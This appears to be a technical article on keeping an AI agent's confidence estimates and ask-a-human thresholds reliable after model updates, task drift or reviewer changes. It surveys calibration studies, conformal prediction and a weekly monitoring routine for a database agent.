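The tests used two altered versions of LIBERO, with changes such as different objects, camera positions and lighting. With the robot model OpenVLA-OFT, the method had Brier scores of 0.045 and 0.033 on the two versions, while an earlier method based on the probabilities of the robot's actions scored 0.165 and 0.175.

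However, the researchers refitted the two numbers on outcomes from each altered suite before testing. The results therefore show that the familiarity score is still useful after a change once someone has collected new outcomes. They don't show that the original confidence would have stayed accurate.

Run length may also have helped the method. The researchers measured confidence halfway through each run, which for a successful run meant half the time it took to succeed. Failed runs usually last longer, so the method probably had more steps to score by their halfway point. It used the highest score so far, which can rise but never fall as a run continues.

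Even after refitting, the method was sometimes badly overconfident. Another robot model, π0.5, succeeded in 96.6% of runs after semantic changes to the tasks. Before the runs began, the method's log loss was 0.15, about the same as for always predicting a 96.6% chance of success. Halfway through, log loss had worsened to 0.94, and the Brier score was 0.034, equal to the share of runs that failed. Both scores would be expected if the method had been almost certain of success in nearly every run, including the failures. Dehao Huang and colleagues found similarly high log loss after lighting changes and suspect that it came from a small number of failed runs in which the method was very overconfident.

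In trials on a physical robot arm, the confidence was less informative than in simulation. The robot placed a cup in 48 of 50 attempts, put a toy duck in a cooker in 43 of 53, and folded a towel in 24 of 48. The Brier scores were 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271. Always stating each task's overall success rate as the confidence would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250, although nobody would know those rates exactly in advance.

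### A new agent with the old doubt signal

Some doubt signals come from a separate model that monitors the agent, and a developer may keep this model when the agent changes. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested this kind of reuse on 4,989 coding runs by ten models. A predictor learned to forecast success or failure from the early steps of some models' runs, then made forecasts for a model that was not in its training data. It made a forecast when its confidence was at least 95%.

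The predictor's calibration usually carried over to unseen models. Its calibration error typically differed between two such models by about 2 percentage points for forecasts of success and 4 for forecasts of failure. There were two exceptions: it was about 14 points too confident that GPT-5-mini would succeed, and about 11 points too confident that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail. These errors kept the same direction when Cao changed the training models, resampled the tasks or corrected for each model's true success rate.

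An agent that used this predictor to decide when to ask would ask too rarely in the first case and too often in the second. A developer who saw only the average over ten models would miss both errors. The errors may depend on the benchmark. On a second benchmark, the predictor's confidence was never high enough to forecast a success for GPT-5-mini, and the error for Claude Opus 4.6 did not clearly reappear.

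An update can also make the model's confidence less accurate. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked calibration during the training of image classifiers and the fine-tuning of Llama3-8B on multiple-choice questions. Calibration was best at an early stage, then got worse while accuracy barely improved. In an image classifier they examined closely, cases that had looked uncertain early on ended up with almost as much confidence as the easy ones. Their remedy penalises the model when its predictions move too far from those of the early version. A developer who checks only accuracy after fine-tuning an agent could miss this loss of calibration.

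Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, tested whether a doubt signal built for one version of a model works on another. Their system, CoCal, pairs the model with a companion, a small network that reads the model's internal state and predicts whether the model's answer is right. The researchers saved Qwen3-8B's internal states and results at every stage of its training on mathematics, and trained the companion on them. The companion didn't change the model, so it didn't affect the answers.

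On five sets of mathematics problems, the companion had an average AUROC of 0.896 and an ECE of 0.096. The researchers then trained each companion on data up to one of three points in the model's training and tested it on the model at the other two points. Performance dropped little, with AUROC between 0.869 and 0.893 and ECE between 0.092 and 0.119.

Ni and colleagues also tried the companion on versions of Qwen3-8B that had been trained to state their own confidence. On the version trained with DCPO, the companion beat the model's own confidence at all three points. On the version trained with RLCR, it did so at the earliest point, but later results were mixed. They think this is because RLCR makes the model reason about its confidence after answering, which changes its internal state more.

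The companion combines thousands of the model's internal values using fixed weights. If further training changes what those values represent, the same weights may produce a different forecast for an equally good answer. A model with a different number of internal values couldn't use the old companion, so switching to a new model family would mean training a new companion. The method also needs access to the internal values, which companies that rent a model usually don't have.

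Training on several versions of an agent may make a companion more robust. When the questions changed from mathematics to general knowledge, a companion trained on the whole history had an AUROC of 0.726, compared with 0.667 for one trained only on the final version. Both did worse than on mathematics, but the difference between them is a reason to keep labelled runs from old versions.

These studies compare models under controlled changes. None measures a commercial agent's calibration before and after a release, so they don't show how large the errors become in ordinary use.

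### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, even if the agent's confidence is poorly calibrated. Suppose the database agent gives each of two addresses a probability of being the disposable copy. The developer collects 99 past cases with known answers and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the agent gave to the right address. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold.

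Suppose this threshold is 0.7. In a new case, the agent keeps every address whose score is at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 30%. If it gives the two addresses probabilities of 90% and 10%, it keeps only the first and acts. If it gives them 60% and 40%, it keeps both and asks the developer.

The guarantee follows from ranking the right address's score together with the 99 old scores. If the new case is like the old ones, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the agent keeps the right address.

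"Like the old ones" means that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the combined cases is equally likely. Any of the four changes can make this false. For example, a new file format does so because the cases that use it all come at the end.

The guarantee also covers only the average over all cases, so the agent could miss 1% of the time on labelled files and far more often on unlabelled ones. The agent can't miss when it keeps both addresses, so every miss occurs when it acts. If it misses in 10% of all cases and acts in 40%, a quarter of its actions are wrong.

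### Moving the threshold after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption of exchangeability by adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive. Let α be the error rate the developer wants, and α<sub>t</sub> the setting the system currently uses. After each case, the setting becomes

α<sub>t+1</sub> = α<sub>t</sub> + γ(α − err<sub>t</sub>)

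where err<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the agent's set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size.

With a target of 0.1, a step size of 0.01 and a current setting of 0.1, a miss gives

0.1 + 0.01 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.091

The next threshold is then the 90.9th percentile of past scores instead of the 90th, so the agent keeps slightly more addresses and asks slightly more often. If the set had contained the right answer, the setting would have risen to 0.101. A miss lowers the setting nine times as much as a hit raises it, so the changes cancel out when one case in ten is a miss.

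Gibbs and Candès prove that the average error rate approaches the target whatever the data looks like. With these numbers, it is within 91/*T* of 10% after *T* outcomes, which means within 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 0.9 points after 10,000. *When World Models Lie* (2026), a paper on safety checks based on predictions of the future, uses the same update.

A larger step responds faster but makes the agent erratic. With a step of 0.1, a single miss would cut the setting from 0.1 to 0.01, and the agent would ask about almost everything for the next few cases. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) calls this sensitivity to step size a practical weakness of the method. An agent could meet the long-run target by alternating between far too much caution and far too little.

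Adjusting the threshold also requires feedback on what happened. In their tests on share prices, Gibbs and Candès could observe each day's price movement, and the adaptive method stayed close to its target for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed threshold failed. The database agent gets immediate feedback only when it asks, but its misses all happen when it acts without asking. If a wrong database change takes a week to surface and the agent makes 500 changes a week, it makes all 500 using the old threshold.

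Unnoticed misses are worse, because the system counts them as hits. If people notice only half of the misses, the setting keeps rising until recorded misses reach 10% of cases, when the true miss rate is 20%.

### Judging the agent and its reviewers together

A threshold can also become wrong because the people behind the fallback have changed. READY, the framework that Chatrath and colleagues used for their tests on patients' records, therefore sets a target for the whole workflow. If the agent handles a share *k* of cases alone and gets a share *a* of them right, and reviewers get a share *h* of the rest right, the reliability of the whole is

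*k* × *a* + (1 − *k*) × *h*

Each agent's confidence threshold was chosen on 375 cases, aiming for reliability 5 percentage points above the target to allow for luck. The threshold was then fixed and tested on another 375 cases. An agent qualified only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability was above the target. Across the targets tried, 46% of thresholds passed without the 5-point margin and 95% passed with it. GLM-5.2 still failed at a target of 76% because its interval extended down to 72.5%, although its estimated reliability was 76.2%. It needed review of only 10.9% of cases.

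The researchers assumed that reviewers get 90% of cases right, and calculated how far this could fall before an agent no longer qualified. With Sonnet 5, the workflow would still qualify if reviewers got 68% right. With GPT-5.6-Luna, they had to get 89% right, so slightly more careless reviewing would disqualify it. A developer can use this minimum accuracy to decide how closely to watch the reviewers.

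Chatrath and colleagues also set out what to redo after a change:

- If only the target, the cost of review or the assumed skill of the reviewers changes, the developer can recalculate from saved runs.
- If the definition of success changes, the developer can score the saved runs again, provided the logs contain everything the new definition needs.
- If the agent, its tools or the kinds of case change, the agent has to do the test again.

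Recalculation works here only because review comes after the agent has finished. READY leaves open how to detect any of these changes.

### A monitoring routine

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as change-point detection, in which a monitor tries to notice quickly that data has departed from its earlier pattern without raising too many false alarms. It lists many possible sources of drift, including the users' requests, the model, its tools, feedback from users and the rules on what the model should refuse. A developer could monitor the database agent as follows:

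1. Record the stated confidence, the agent's version, the kind of task, the overseer, the choice to act or fall back, and the outcome with its date.
2. Every week, have someone check a random sample of runs from each confidence band, including runs that nobody flagged, and draw the reliability chart from these checks.
3. Let the agent act on a few low-confidence tasks where mistakes are easy to undo, and use shadow runs for the others. Otherwise, the agent's doubt hides the evidence that would correct it.
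4. Track how often the agent falls back, for each kind of task.
5. Place known errors among the approvals to measure how many the reviewers catch.

The fallback rate gives the quickest warning because it can be measured without waiting for outcomes. If the agent normally falls back in 20% of 1,000 weekly runs, chance alone would rarely push the rate above 24%. A rise is a good reason to check more runs that week, although the cause may be harder tasks rather than a fault in the agent. A steady rate doesn't prove the agent is safe, because an overconfident agent may not fall back when inputs are unfamiliar.

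Triggers based on success rates have to allow for noise. Suppose the developer checks 100 runs a week in the 85% band. If nothing has changed, fewer than 78 will succeed in about 2% of weeks. With five such bands, a trigger set to fire below 78 would raise a false alarm about once every nine weeks, and one set to fire below 75 would raise one about once every 15 months. But if the true success rate fell to 75%, the first trigger would catch it in about 72% of weeks and the second in about 45%. The lower trigger may suit easily reversed work, and the higher one suits work that could destroy data.

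Checking this many runs is expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many labels from another model. In a test on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model that answers questions, the method raised the alarm sooner, and more accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates.

The pattern of the alarm suggests what to do next:

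| What the checks show | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates have moved, but AUROC is steady overall and within each kind of task | A new mix of tasks, or an agent that is better or worse overall | Recalibrate on recent outcomes |
| The chart has flattened and AUROC has fallen | Unfamiliar inputs, or new kinds of mistakes | Ask more often on the affected tasks, and retrain on them |
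| One version of the agent is off the line and the others are not | An update | Go back to the old version, or recalibrate or retrain the signal for the new one |
| Overrides have fallen, but checked success rates have not moved | Less attentive overseers | Stop using recent approvals as labels, and recalculate the value of asking |

After every model update, the developer should test the doubt signal before release instead of waiting for the weekly checks. A company that updates its agent every few hours, as Cursor has done, has no time to collect live outcomes first. It can instead run the new version on a fixed set of test tasks. Saved runs are not enough, because they contain only the old version's mistakes. The tasks should produce natural errors, since a signal that catches injected faults can still miss natural ones. For the first few hundred live runs, the developer can also make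 the new version ask more often, then lower the confidence threshold for acting without asking as checked outcomes come in.
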